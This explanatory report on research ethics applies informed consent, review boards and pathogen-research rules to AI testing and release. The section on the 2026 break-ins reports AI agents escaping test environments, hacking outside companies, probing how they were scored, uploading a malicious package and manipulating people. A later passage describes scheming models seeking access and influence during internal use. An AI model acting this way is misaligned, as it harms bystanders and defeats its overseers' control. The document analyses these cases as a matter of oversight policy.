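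Few people read such terms anyway. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service about sharing their data with employers and handing over their first-born child as payment. People about to confide in a chatbot may be more careful than students signing up for an unknown site, but they would have to be vastly more careful for a click to be good evidence that they understood the terms.

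Medical consent forms have also become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them, according to Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. But a researcher can make up for a bad form by talking to participants and asking them to explain the study back.

A company might answer that it owes users only the chance to understand the test. Some philosophers similarly argue that a doctor may not be to blame if a patient ignores a simple explanation. Even on this view, the patient must have been able to understand the explanation with some effort. A long contract that never mentions the test doesn't give users that chance, but one screen that explains it plainly before it starts probably would.

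Voluntariness is easier to satisfy. Adults who dislike one chatbot's terms can usually choose another or none, although employees who must use it at work have much less choice. The Petrie-Flom Center (2023), a health law center at Harvard, explains that the Common Rule protects research participants from undue influence more strongly than the common law protects patients, because researchers seek information and do not act in the participant's best interests. Participants cannot waive this protection. The Rule also bans consent wording that makes participants appear to give up legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence. Terms of service commonly limit the company's liability, so a board could not accept them as a consent form even if every user read them.

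Users cannot leave a test they don't know about. They can close their accounts at any time, but then they lose the whole service, whereas a patient who leaves a drug trial can still see a doctor. A company can take someone out of a test and delete the logs, but Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that once personal data has entered a model's training set, removing its influence is technically hard and may be impossible on a large scale.

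### Risks that nobody can describe

A short, clear notice would fix many of these faults if the developer knew what to write in it. A more radical objection denies that it could:

1. People can consent to something only if they understand what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can reliably predict what an advanced AI system will do, or fully explain its decisions.
3. Nobody can therefore tell users what they are agreeing to.
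4. Users therefore cannot consent, and a developer that releases such a system experiments on them without consent.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has defended the second premise at length. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even when people know its final goals. His proof supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy also argues that for certain decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*,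 which he wrote with a co-author, makes similar claims about today's systems.

The proof covers only superintelligence and rules out only accurate prediction of its specific decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance, and patients usually decide on the basis of statistics. A surgeon may know that two in a hundred patients develop an infection without knowing which two. Anaesthetists use drugs whose workings scientists still don't fully understand. Nobody could consent to an operation if consent required knowing what will happen to each patient and why.

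A harder case is a risk for which nobody has statistics, as when people take a new drug for the first time. Where appropriate, the Common Rule requires researchers to tell participants that a treatment may carry "currently unforeseeable" risks. The volunteers then know the important fact that nobody can be sure what the drug will do to them. After TGN1412 put six men in intensive care, regulators changed how researchers stagger doses, but did not conclude that nobody can consent to a first dose.

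The first premise therefore demands too much, because people can understand that a risk is unknown. But a volunteer in a first-in-human trial agrees only to one substance at a planned dose, with a period of observation and a doctor nearby. A chatbot user agrees to open-ended contact with software that the company may replace several times a year. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) calls this the problem of radical ignorance. Some AI systems can change how they work, so people cannot know when they consent what they are agreeing to in the future. The article argues that imperfectly informed consent can still be valid if institutions protect people's autonomy.

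In a drug trial, a board reviews changes to the protocol, researchers tell participants about important new risks, and anyone may leave. A warning about unknown risks is therefore a better basis for consent in a trial than in the terms of service of a company that answers to no such board.

A company can also appeal to uncertainty only about what it cannot know. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor (2024) argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance or a false belief can undermine a person's consent even if it leaves their autonomy intact. Suppose users wrongly assume that a company has tested its companion chatbot for emotional dependence. The company may not know how many people will become dependent, but it can tell users in one sentence that it has not done the testing.

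The reply from medicine also works only for people who can refuse. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, called research on artificial general intelligence (AI able to solve problems in any field) unethical because it could lead to human extinction or create machines that suffer. Yampolskiy proposed review boards like medicine's, on which AI experts would judge whether a project might lead to such a system. Those that might could lose funding or be banned, with a possible exception for safety research. This argument for review doesn't depend on consent because, although a volunteer can accept an unknown risk to their own liver, nobody can accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else.

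### When medicine allows research without consent

Section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule lets a board waive consent for minimal-risk research under certain conditions, which Facebook's defenders thought its study could meet. If the research uses identifiable information, the researchers must also show that they could not practicably do it with anonymous information. A test comparing two chatbot greetings would easily qualify for a waiver, but a test comparing two AI companion personalities might not, because users could become dependent on the companion.

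The company would also struggle to show that asking users for consent was impracticable. Unlike a hospital that may be unable to trace ten thousand former patients, it could ask ten million users overnight through its app. It would have to argue instead that asking would spoil the result, for example because users who knew about the two personalities would react to them differently.

Even then, the board could change the consent process without dropping it, because the same section lets researchers omit or alter some of the required information. A company could ask users to agree to join tests over the next six months, tell them which kinds of changes it might make and which it never would, let them opt out at any time, and describe each test afterward. Participants in one of the 2026 persuasion studies agreed to roughly these terms, without knowing whether they would talk to a person or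 an AI. For most A/B tests that carry some risk, this kind of consent would fit better than a full waiver.

A different exception covers emergencies, such as when a patient arrives at hospital unconscious after a car crash. The FDA allows a trial without consent if the condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part could directly benefit the patient. There must also be no feasible way to ask in time or to identify likely patients beforehand. The researchers must consult the community where the trial will take place, publish the trial's plans and risks before it starts, and publish the results afterwards. In an American trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, residents who objected could wear a bracelet saying so.

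An ordinary A/B test meets almost none of these conditions, since its users are awake and in no danger. A test of which reply best helps a suicidal user comes closer to meeting them. The company cannot stop to explain a study to a user in the middle of a crisis, and it does not know in advance which users will have a crisis. But it could ask all its users for consent beforehand, which an emergency department cannot do with its patients. Consulting people who have survived such crises would also be sensible.

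Some trials randomise whole hospitals, schools or villages, often because the treatment works on the group. In a trial published in 2013, 43 American hospitals tested different ways of preventing infections in intensive care. One set of hospitals gave every patient antiseptic washes and a nasal ointment, and bloodstream infections there fell by 44%. Boards waived individual consent. *The Ottawa Statement* (2012), guidelines for these trials, accepts a waiver only if the trial would not be feasible without one and involves no more than minimal risk. A hospital director or head teacher may need to give permission for the institution, but cannot consent for the people in it.

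Group randomisation would suit a trial of an AI tutor in whole schools, or an experiment like the Zurich team's on an online forum, where members read one another's conversations and the moderators could give or refuse permission. It is a poor model for the usual A/B test, which assigns accounts one at a time.

### Teenagers

American research rules require a parent's permission for most research on children and, if the child is capable of it, the child's assent. Assent means positive agreement, so failing to object does not count. The rules set no fixed age for assent and leave the review board to decide whether children are capable of it, considering their age, maturity and psychological state. One parent's permission can be enough if the risk is minimal or the child may benefit directly. If the risk is slightly more than minimal and the child will not benefit, both parents must usually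 agree.

A board can waive parental permission if requiring it would not protect the child, as in studies of abused children, provided that another safeguard replaces it. The exception is relevant to chatbots because some teenagers may use them to discuss things they cannot safely discuss at home.

OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds on 18 August 2026. AP reported that teenagers were already using AI for schoolwork, everyday questions and companionship. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18. The chatbot guides pupils to work through their homework, and OpenAI's rules forbid it to use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours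 and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

OpenAI has a good reason to apply these protections automatically, because the teenagers most at risk could turn them down if asked to assent. But the protections do not replace a parent's permission and the teenager's assent for research. OpenAI's announcement describes no step at which a parent approves the teenager's use or the teenager agrees to join tests. Its general terms have required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but a child can accept those terms alone. If OpenAI compared two kinds of break reminder on teenage users, their parents might never hear about it.

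OpenAI has also begun to publish evaluations of how its models handle self-harm, eating disorders and other sensitive subjects with users under 18. These evaluations can reveal bad replies, but measuring how months of use affect teenagers requires research on real teenagers, some of which OpenAI has offered to fund. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that the company opened applications for $5 million in grants on 8 September, three weeks after the launch began. It planned to announce decisions by 13 November and wanted an interim update in the first quarter of 2027. Reviewers would consider whether a project could produce trustworthy findings even if they were unfavourable to AI companies, but OpenAI did not require grantees to publish or register their studies in advance.

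University researchers who recruit teenagers normally need an ethics board's approval, a parent's permission and the teenager's assent. A psychologist who interviews fifty teenagers about ChatGPT therefore has to meet a stricter standard than OpenAI does when it changes ChatGPT for all its teenage users.

Another company, Character.AI, excluded under-18s from open-ended chat with its companion chatbots in November 2025, according to SmarterArticles. A bill that would bar companion chatbots for minors throughout the United States passed a Senate committee unanimously in April 2026. Exclusion avoids the problem of consent, but it has a drawback that is well known in medicine. Researchers long kept children out of many drug trials, so doctors had to guess which doses were safe for them.

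### Bystanders and the break-ins of 2026

A parent can consent for a child whom the company knows about, but nobody consents for bystanders, the people it never meant to involve. Research ethicists long paid little attention to bystanders, whose position the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman examined in *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005). For example, a volunteer in a vaccine trial may infect a relative, and a patient who stops taking HIV drugs for a study may infect a partner. Neither the relative nor the partner has signed a consent form, and the only risks that the Common Rule's approval criteria require a board to weigh are those to subjects.

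Reviewers have sometimes gone further than the Rule requires to protect bystanders. Researchers wanted to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. In 2017 an expert panel advised against it for the time being, partly because the volunteers might pass the virus to sexual partners and endanger a pregnancy. Researchers can ask for the agreement of bystanders they can identify, such as an HIV patient's partner. Otherwise, they have to reduce the risk, for instance by keeping infected volunteers on a ward until they are no longer contagious.

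AI developers put unknown bystanders at risk in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May and began hacking other companies in July, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

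Anthropic (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026) described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026) and The Indian Express (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, September 2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins.

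| Test | Who suffered harm or was at risk | Who had agreed to the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking evaluation | Hugging Face, and potentially the users of its platform | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four incidents | The owners of the outside systems, and anyone who might have installed a malicious package that one model uploaded to a public software repository | Anthropic |
| Meta's and Google's tests | The outside companies, three of them in Google's case | Meta and Google |
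| A British government test of an Anthropic model | People whom the model manipulated | The testers and presumably Anthropic |

The manipulated people come closest to being human subjects, because the model interacted with them and the testers may have records of how they responded. But the testers were studying the model, so a board might still have classed them as bystanders.

Companies often consent to attacks on their own systems by hiring security firms to look for weaknesses, under contracts that state what the testers may touch. A developer could likewise test its agents only on systems whose owners had agreed. But this would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not chosen it as a target and so had no reason to ask for its consent. To protect such bystanders, the developer needs to check that the test environment is isolated and stop the test as soon as an agent escapes.

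Bystanders also need to hear about a break-in quickly so that they can limit the damage. Medical rules would not guarantee this. Under the Common Rule, researchers must report unexpected problems to the board and other authorities, but this duty does not require them to tell the injured bystander. The compensation required by the Declaration of Helsinki covers only participants.

### Collective approval and the veto

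A general release affects far more bystanders than an escaped test does, and most of them can't avoid it. Linnet Taylor objected in *Issues in Science and Technology* that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety even though they are the subjects of the experiment. TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* (2023) says that patients sign a consent form for medical procedures, but the public has no equivalent for dangerous new technologies.

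Giving everyone a consent form would not work either. Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that individual consent suits decisions that affect people one at a time. A patient who refuses an operation does not stop anyone else from having it. If everyone affected by a new power station had to consent, each could veto it, and society could hardly build anything. An A/B test is more like the operation, because the company can leave out anyone who refuses. But a general release also affects people who never use the chatbot, such as a teacher who has to mark essays it wrote, which makes it more like the power station.

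In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposed that everyone, including bystanders, has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most people also benefit from roads. An AI developer could not justify break-ins this way if it kept the profits and left strangers to pay for the repairs.

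The legal scholars Pozen and Levinson (2026) distinguish legal strategies that strengthen consent from those that accommodate its failure. Collective approval, one of van de Poel's conditions, accommodates its failure by letting a legitimate body decide for everyone. A legislature could, for instance, license releases above a certain level of capability. A company would still need to ask the people in an A/B test, since they can each refuse individually.

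Deciding who counts as the community is difficult. In November 2016, residents of the Florida Keys voted on a plan to release genetically modified mosquitoes to reduce the population of a disease-spreading species. About 58% of voters in the county supported it, but in Key Haven, the neighbourhood chosen for the trial, about 65% opposed it. The votes were not binding, and the local mosquito control board approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys, where releases began in 2021. An AI company cannot move its release to a more willing neighbourhood, because a new model can reach people in most countries on the same day, and no legislature represents them all.

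## Can an ethics board judge risks to society as a whole?

The Common Rule excludes most effects on society from American ethics boards' decisions. Under section 46.111(a)(2), which eCFR reproduces, a board weighing a study's risks should ignore "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. But the board may count the importance of the same knowledge in the study's favour. For example, a board reviewing a study of how chatbots change political opinions can consider the value of what scientists would learn about persuasion, but should ignore the risk that people will use the findings to manipulate voters.

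The board does not have to ask whether the public would benefit, either. According to *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research*, federal advisory bodies have recommended public benefit requirements, but the government never put them into the Common Rule. The article argues that the rule's clause about important knowledge is not such a requirement.

### A Medicaid experiment and the origin of the clause

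In the 1970s, American officials tested changes to welfare programmes on some of the people who depended on them, and beneficiaries in three states sued. *Health Care Cost Containment Experiments* describes how courts in California and New York let the experiments continue because the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare had judged that they served the aims of the Social Security Act. In Georgia, the experiment required patients on Medicaid (public health insurance for poor people) to pay part of the cost of their care. The plaintiffs there also argued that the rules on research with human subjects applied. In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), the United States District Court in northern Georgia agreed that an ethics board had to review the experiment first.

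The patients had sued David Mathews, the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department wrote those rules. Ten days after the ruling, he signed the *Secretary's Interpretation of "Subject at Risk"* (1976), which said the rules had never been intended to protect people from the effects of research "directed at social or economic changes". Mathews measured ordinary risk by the life of the average American, who has to work and pay for medical care. By that measure, an experiment that made welfare recipients do the same did not put them at risk. An AI company could use the same reasoning to argue that losing a job to a machine is an ordinary risk of working life.

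The national commission that wrote the Belmont Report recommended the clause excluding long-range effects in 1978. It thought these effects might matter to a university deciding whether to host a study, and that the board could then advise the university's leaders. The regulation kept the exclusion but does not mention the advice. In 1979 the department also proposed exempting large-scale research on the effects of social or economic change, according to *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*. The department later exempted many experiments with federal benefit programmes, on the grounds that senior officials already reviewed them.

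A good argument for the clause is that boards would have a lot of power over which questions researchers may ask if they could reject a study because of where its findings might lead. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* gives the example of a review committee at the Massachusetts public health department. The department might have an interest in a study's outcome if the results could oblige it to act. Similarly, an AI company's own board might want to block a study of whether its chatbot makes people dependent, because the results could lead to regulation. The clause would stop the board from giving possible regulation as a reason to reject the study.

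### What the clause leaves out for AI

Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on fifty medical secretaries. An ethics board would consider the secretaries' privacy and any stress the system caused them, but not whether other hospitals might read the results and dismiss their own secretaries.

The same would happen in a trial of whether a model helps untrained volunteers do laboratory work with viruses. The board would make sure the volunteers were safe but disregard the possibility that the published results would show a terrorist which model to use. If researchers studied how programmers could use AI to build better AI more quickly, the board would not ask whether faster progress might make later systems harder to control.

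The clause does not cover harm to bystanders during a study, but *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that some writers still doubt that boards should consider it. SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, took the opposite view in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. It recommended that boards identify and try to minimise research risks to living people who do not meet the definition of a human subject. A board that followed this advice could ask whether an AI agent might escape from a test. But a test without human subjects, like most of those that led to the break-ins of summer 2026, would not normally reach a board.

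The Declaration of Helsinki goes only slightly further. It requires an assessment of risks to groups, but only to those "involved in the research". The same paragraph mentions other groups only as possible beneficiaries, and only if they are affected by the condition under study. The requirement therefore covers a village that takes part in a trial but not secretaries at other hospitals.

### How a safe product can do collective harm

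Suppose a company wants to test a chatbot that leans slightly towards one political party. In Kalla's experiment, hidden persuasion moved opinions by about one percentage point. A board that considered each participant separately would see about a 1% chance of changing that person's mind, hardly more than a newspaper might achieve. The board could reasonably approve the trial if participants agreed beforehand to some concealment and the researchers explained everything afterwards.

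Suppose the company releases the chatbot in a country where 50 million people vote, and half of them use it. If one in a hundred users switched from one party to its rival, the gap between the parties would change by 500,000 votes, or 1% of the total, because each of the 250,000 switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That would be enough to reverse a close election, even though no voter was injured or could prove that the chatbot had changed their vote. Kalla measured views on economic policy, and votes may be harder to move. But even if a trial found that the effect on each participant was harmless, it could not show that the release would be.

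Some collective harms do not show up in individual participants. If a coding assistant put the same rare flaw into thousands of programs, a trial with 500 programmers might show only that they worked faster and had a few more bugs to fix. An attacker who discovered the flaw could break into many of those programs at once.

Stanford University responded to this gap by setting up a separate review of social harms alongside its ethics board. Biologists had created separate reviews decades earlier because they feared their experiments could harm people outside the laboratory.

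### Asilomar and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Researchers would use safer laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The scientists thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the precautions then available.

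The Asilomar meeting had no legal power, but it could stop experiments because the researchers in a small field were willing to wait, and because the NIH, which funded much of their work, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. AI companies have investors and paying customers, and they do not all depend on a single funder. The leading companies did not pause when an open letter in March 2023, signed by thousands of people, asked AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months.

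The NIH also set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which first met just after Asilomar. The committee advised the NIH's director on which experiments to forbid or allow, and some could not begin until it had reviewed them and the director had approved. As evidence accumulated that most recombinant bacteria were less dangerous than biologists had feared, the NIH relaxed its rules. The committee then turned to gene therapy and debated proposed trials in public. In 1997 it lost its role in approving these trials, which the FDA already regulated. It stopped reviewing individual trials in 2019 and became a general adviser on new technologies.

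This history is encouraging because it shows that strict rules for an uncertain technology need not be permanent. But the NIH could relax its rules safely because the feared harms did not appear under containment. A frontier AI developer may have less time to learn, since it can produce a considerably more capable model within months. The committee's public debates would also be hard to copy for AI, because publicly discussing how a model could attack a power grid might help attackers.

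A biosafety committee at each institution applies the NIH's rules. It must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the community's interest in health and the environment. An ethics board needs only one outside member. A biosafety committee can refuse an experiment that has no human participants, because it considers what would happen if the organism escaped. That makes it a better model than an ethics board for overseeing tests of AI agents with hacking skills.

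Biosafety committees may soon have more to review. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a new policy that would cover all biohazards and strengthen the committees, while reducing the burden on low-risk research. The public could comment until 19 October 2026.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, two research teams revealed that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus could cause a pandemic if it escaped or if someone copied the work. The US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014, then replaced the pause in 2017 with special reviews by the funding department. In 2024 it merged its rules on research that others could misuse with its rules on research that could create pandemic pathogens. The new rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

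On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. In notices that May and June, the NIH told researchers how it would carry out the order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists these notices. A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. It replaced the 2024 rules, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health preparedness agency.

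The United States Government policy (2026) names seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of them cannot receive federal funding if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These consequences include a surge of patients that impairs the health system, and damage to agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Under the Common Rule, boards must ignore many consequences of this kind, but this policy makes them part of the test for funding.

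Research that might fall under the ban, but does not clearly do so, needs several reviews. The lead researcher first works with a committee at their institution to assess the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, a single national review body examines it and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names. The funding agency still makes the final decision. If researchers later find that their work may be dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for new ones in the life sciences for up to five years.

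Scientists criticised the policy as too strict and too vague. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who wants the government to invest in safe laboratories and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the wording would complicate the rules. *Why the New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), from the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that one of these supporters, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

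The policy's text partly supports this criticism. It bans dangerous research outright, but a footnote asks reviewers to weigh the possible contribution to new medicines against the harm. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. Huxiu reported that 40 projects the government had suspended in 2025 would stay suspended in the meantime. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. AI reviewers could make the same mistake if they had to stop anything that might harm society but had no threshold for how likely or how large the harm must be.

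The policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, microbes made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. In theory they could threaten all life on Earth, but scientists disagree about whether to prohibit the work at this stage. Yampolskiy's proposal to ban some research on artificial general intelligence is similarly meant to stop researchers before they make something that nobody may be able to contain.

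### Training and internal use

Pathogen review fits frontier AI better than ethics review does in one important way. Pathogen reviewers ask what an experiment could produce, so they can begin before anyone is exposed. This matters for AI because a model can be dangerous before its release. Someone might steal it, the company's own staff might misuse it, or it might act against the company's wishes while helping to build the next model.

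Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine this last danger in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They use "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only within the company that developed it. They are particularly worried about "scheming" models, which secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A scheming model that did research for the company could gain access to computers and influence over later models before any outsider had examined it. They also worry that a company with a highly capable private model could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

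When Stix and colleagues wrote their report in April 2025, Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so internal use is no longer a minor stage before release. Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use, limiting who can use a model and for what, and sharing safety information with selected government agencies. A technical team would monitor the model, and an oversight board would supervise decisions about its use. They address these recommendations to companies, so executives could still appoint and overrule the board. They say they chose this audience because their report's scope was limited, and that companies may not be the best place to intervene.

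A review of training would need several decision points. Reviewers could examine the plan before a large training run, look at test results from partly trained versions, and then decide whether employees or AI agents may use the finished model. The pathogen policy's duty to halt after an unexpected result would work well for training. If a half-trained model unexpectedly proved able to break into well-defended networks, the company would have to pause training and report the result. Pausing would be expensive, since chips might stand idle, but the company could save the model and resume later.

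A ban on dangerous outcomes would suit AI less well than virus research. A virologist usually knows which property of a virus an experiment might change. When a company trains a general-purpose model, the same improvements may help the model find, repair and exploit security flaws, so a ban on models that can hack could also ban models that are good at programming. The Asilomar approach of matching precautions to danger is more suitable. Anthropic has adopted a version of it, with AI safety levels loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

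Most of the pathogen policy would not bind AI companies either, because its main sanction is the loss of federal money. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for grants or contracts. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is mostly outside the ban, but a federally funded laboratory that planned to make one of those agents would need to comply.

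American law on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, would be a better starting point. Laboratories must register to possess them, whoever pays for the work, and need federal approval before certain experiments, including some that would make a pathogen resistant to drugs. A similar AI law could require companies to register very large training runs and seek approval for particular kinds of internal use. Regulators would find it harder to decide what to list, because predicting a model's abilities is harder than identifying a virus.

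### Four existing systems for frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have written safety frameworks that list which dangerous abilities they will test for and what precautions they will take if they find any. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Governments have created testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which examine models with the developers' cooperation.

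| System | Prior approval | Independence | Power to stop | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company approves its own plans | Company leaders decide, sometimes after outside tests | The company can stop training, internal use or release | The framework and reports on major models, with details that the company selects |
| SB 53 | None | The company assesses its own risks and reports to the state | None in advance, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The framework and a report on each new model, but not the summaries of risks from internal use |
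| EU code | None, but the AI Office receives a safety report by the time of release | Outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Under the AI Act, regulators can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model | Summaries of the framework and reports, where necessary |
| Testing institutes | None | Independent of the company, but usually dependent on it for access | None | Some of their findings |

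None of the four gives an outsider an ethics board's power to approve work in advance. Only the company can reliably stop a model before anyone uses it. OpenAI did this under its own rules when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company can also rewrite its rules. A testing institute may find a serious danger and then have to rely on the company to act.

SB 53 deals most directly with internal use. It requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The state can learn about a danger before a model is released, but the law does not let the office refuse permission. The EU's code asks developers to assess models throughout their development, but it is less clear how far the AI Act's duties cover a model that a company never puts on the market.

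The two systems also cover different harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developers' control. The chatbot that shifted 250,000 votes would fall outside it. The EU code might cover that chatbot, because its four main risks are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Job losses are not included in either SB 53's definition or the EU code's four main risks.

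### Committees or legislatures?

Critics can argue that a committee should not make many of these judgements. An economist may be able to estimate how many clerks a model will replace, but that expertise gives them no special right to decide whether cheaper services are worth the lost jobs. Voters can remove a legislator who decides badly, but not a member of a review board. A legislature can also raise unemployment benefits or change election law, which may be better responses than blocking a model. The argument is strong for jobs and political persuasion but weaker for stolen models and escaped agents, because almost everyone wants to prevent those and the main disagreements are technical ones about how likely they are and which precautions work.

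Political approval also doesn't protect the individuals in an experiment. Mathews had legal authority to approve the Medicaid experiment, and he used his position to argue that the patients needed no ethics review. A legislature that allowed a national test of AI tutors would still need someone to check what happened to each pupil.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, combined expert evidence with democratic decision-making when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976. The city council asked for a moratorium on the riskier experiments and had a board of residents, most of them without scientific training, examine the dispute. The residents heard scientists on both sides for several months and recommended letting the research continue with stricter safeguards than the NIH required. In February 1977 the council turned their advice into a law that also covered privately funded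 work. Unlike Harvard, which could not easily move to another city, an AI company may be able to avoid such a law by training its next model in another country.

A legislature could decide which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, then give an agency the power to apply those limits to particular models, because no legislature has time to vote on every training run. Legislation would also provide the necessary authority over private companies. The United States Government acknowledges in its pathogen policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would require further legislation.

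## What happened when review boards were built for technology research?

Companies, universities and conference organisers have set up their own ethics review for technology research without being legally required to. Their boards lack the legal power that American ethics boards have to block a study, but some have found other ways to make researchers take part in review.

### Calo's proposal and Facebook's committee

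The law professor Ryan Calo published *Consumer Subject Review Boards* in 2013, a year before the public heard of Facebook's emotional contagion study. He pointed out that academics must justify experiments on people to a board beforehand, while companies that use the same techniques on thousands of customers need not, even if they hope to profit at the customers' expense. He imagined a firm using detailed data to find the moment when a dieter is least able to resist junk food. But he thought academic review would not suit companies, which have to work quickly and protect trade secrets.

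Under his proposal, the FTC, the Department of Commerce or the industry itself would first commission a set of principles modelled on the Belmont Report. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering. The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit customers. It would examine others more closely, such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before they demand a refund. If the committees were rigorous and open enough, the FTC might give companies that used them some protection from enforcement.

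Sorting projects by their intended benefit would work badly for chatbots. OpenAI's staff could have fast-tracked the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 because users preferred its answers. Calo himself expected companies to game the system. In a comment quoted in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, he still thought a board would have helped Facebook by giving it "a set of established criteria" and a record of why it approved the study.

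Facebook outlined a new review process in October 2014. The Petrie-Flom Center replied that outsiders could not judge the process without knowing who sat on the panel, how it worked and when it would waive consent. Two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, later described the process in a law review article. Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* summarised that article, and Jackman's *Research review at Facebook* (2016) gave a shorter account of the process.

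Every proposal went first to a research lead, an expert in the relevant field trained in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as a change to the colour of a button. If a project studied a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or a deeply personal subject, the lead sent it to a committee of five. The project could start only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible harms.

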